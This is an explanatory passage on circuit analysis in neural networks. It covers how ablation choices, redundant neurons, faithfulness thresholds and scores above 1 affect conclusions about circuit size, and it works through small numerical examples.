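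Taking replacement activations from the partner sentence can also miss part of a circuit. In one of the Python tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues prefer to use average activations for this reason, but they acknowledge that this test is too lenient. If the removed neurons didn't matter, replacing each activation with any value from ordinary text should be harmless, but their circuits did much worse on that test.

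*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the tokens affected and whether to remove single components or connections. No two of the published studies it compares make the same six choices. Some conclusions hold when these choices change. For instance, Arora and colleagues still found that neuron activations gave the smallest circuits when they used zeros as the replacement value, but the exact number of neurons is less certain than that ranking.

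### Neurons that compensate for one another

Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the answer score is their sum, up to a maximum of 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so ablating them separately suggests that neither matters. Removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient of the score is also zero for both neurons, so attribution using this gradient assigns them zero importance.

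If either of two neurons is enough for the full score, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. The rest of the model also reaches the full score without that circuit, so its completeness is 1 instead of 0, which reveals that something is missing. A study that reports only faithfulness would present half of the mechanism as the whole. This redundancy is also a reason to distrust lists of important neurons made by ablating one neuron at a time, a method De Cao and colleagues criticise on the same grounds.

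Similar redundancy occurs in trained models. In the circuit for counting brackets, Gao and colleagues found that one attention layer mostly repeated and amplified what the layer before it had written. They could remove the later layer if they scaled up the earlier one. They warn that such rescaling can hide cases where a component does more than one job. Removing the later layer also lowers the count of parts in the circuit, although the circuit still does the same thing.

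### The threshold returns

A circuit has a definite size only after the researcher decides how faithful it must be. This choice can reverse a comparison between tasks, just as a cut-off on activations can. Suppose that the neurons for two tasks make these contributions to the answer score, and that the contributions simply add up:

| | Contributions | Neurons for 50% of the score | Neurons for 90% |
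|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Translation | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |

Arithmetic needs fewer neurons at 50% and more at 90%. Critical sparsity also depends on a chosen threshold, 99% of the original performance. Merrill and colleagues avoid a percentage by requiring identical predictions, but because each prediction is only a yes or no, their small network could be much less certain than the full one and still pass.

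A higher faithfulness score isn't always better, because some neurons favour the wrong answer and removing them can push the score above 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) averages faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and, on four agreement tasks, reports averages of 1.10 to 1.27 for integrated gradients and 1.12 to 1.65 for its own learned method. A circuit that scores 1.65 favours the right verb more strongly than the full model does, so it can't be an accurate account of what that model does. Measuring the distance from 1 in either direction, as Arora and colleagues do in one of their comparisons, avoids rewarding such circuits.

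Plotting faithfulness against circuit size shows whether a result depends on the faithfulness target. The 16-fold difference between sparse and ordinary models holds at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried. A comparison between two tasks needs the same kind of plot, with the same replacement values and search method for both.

The same plot can test whether the most active neurons are the ones that matter. For one task, a researcher can build circuits of equal size by choosing the neurons with the largest activations, the longest output vectors, or the highest attributions, or by choosing neurons at random. If the circuits chosen by activation are nearly as faithful and complete as those chosen by attribution, activity is a reasonable guide to which neurons matter for that task. If they score closer to the random circuits, a count of active neurons is a poor measure of what the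 model relies on to produce the answer.
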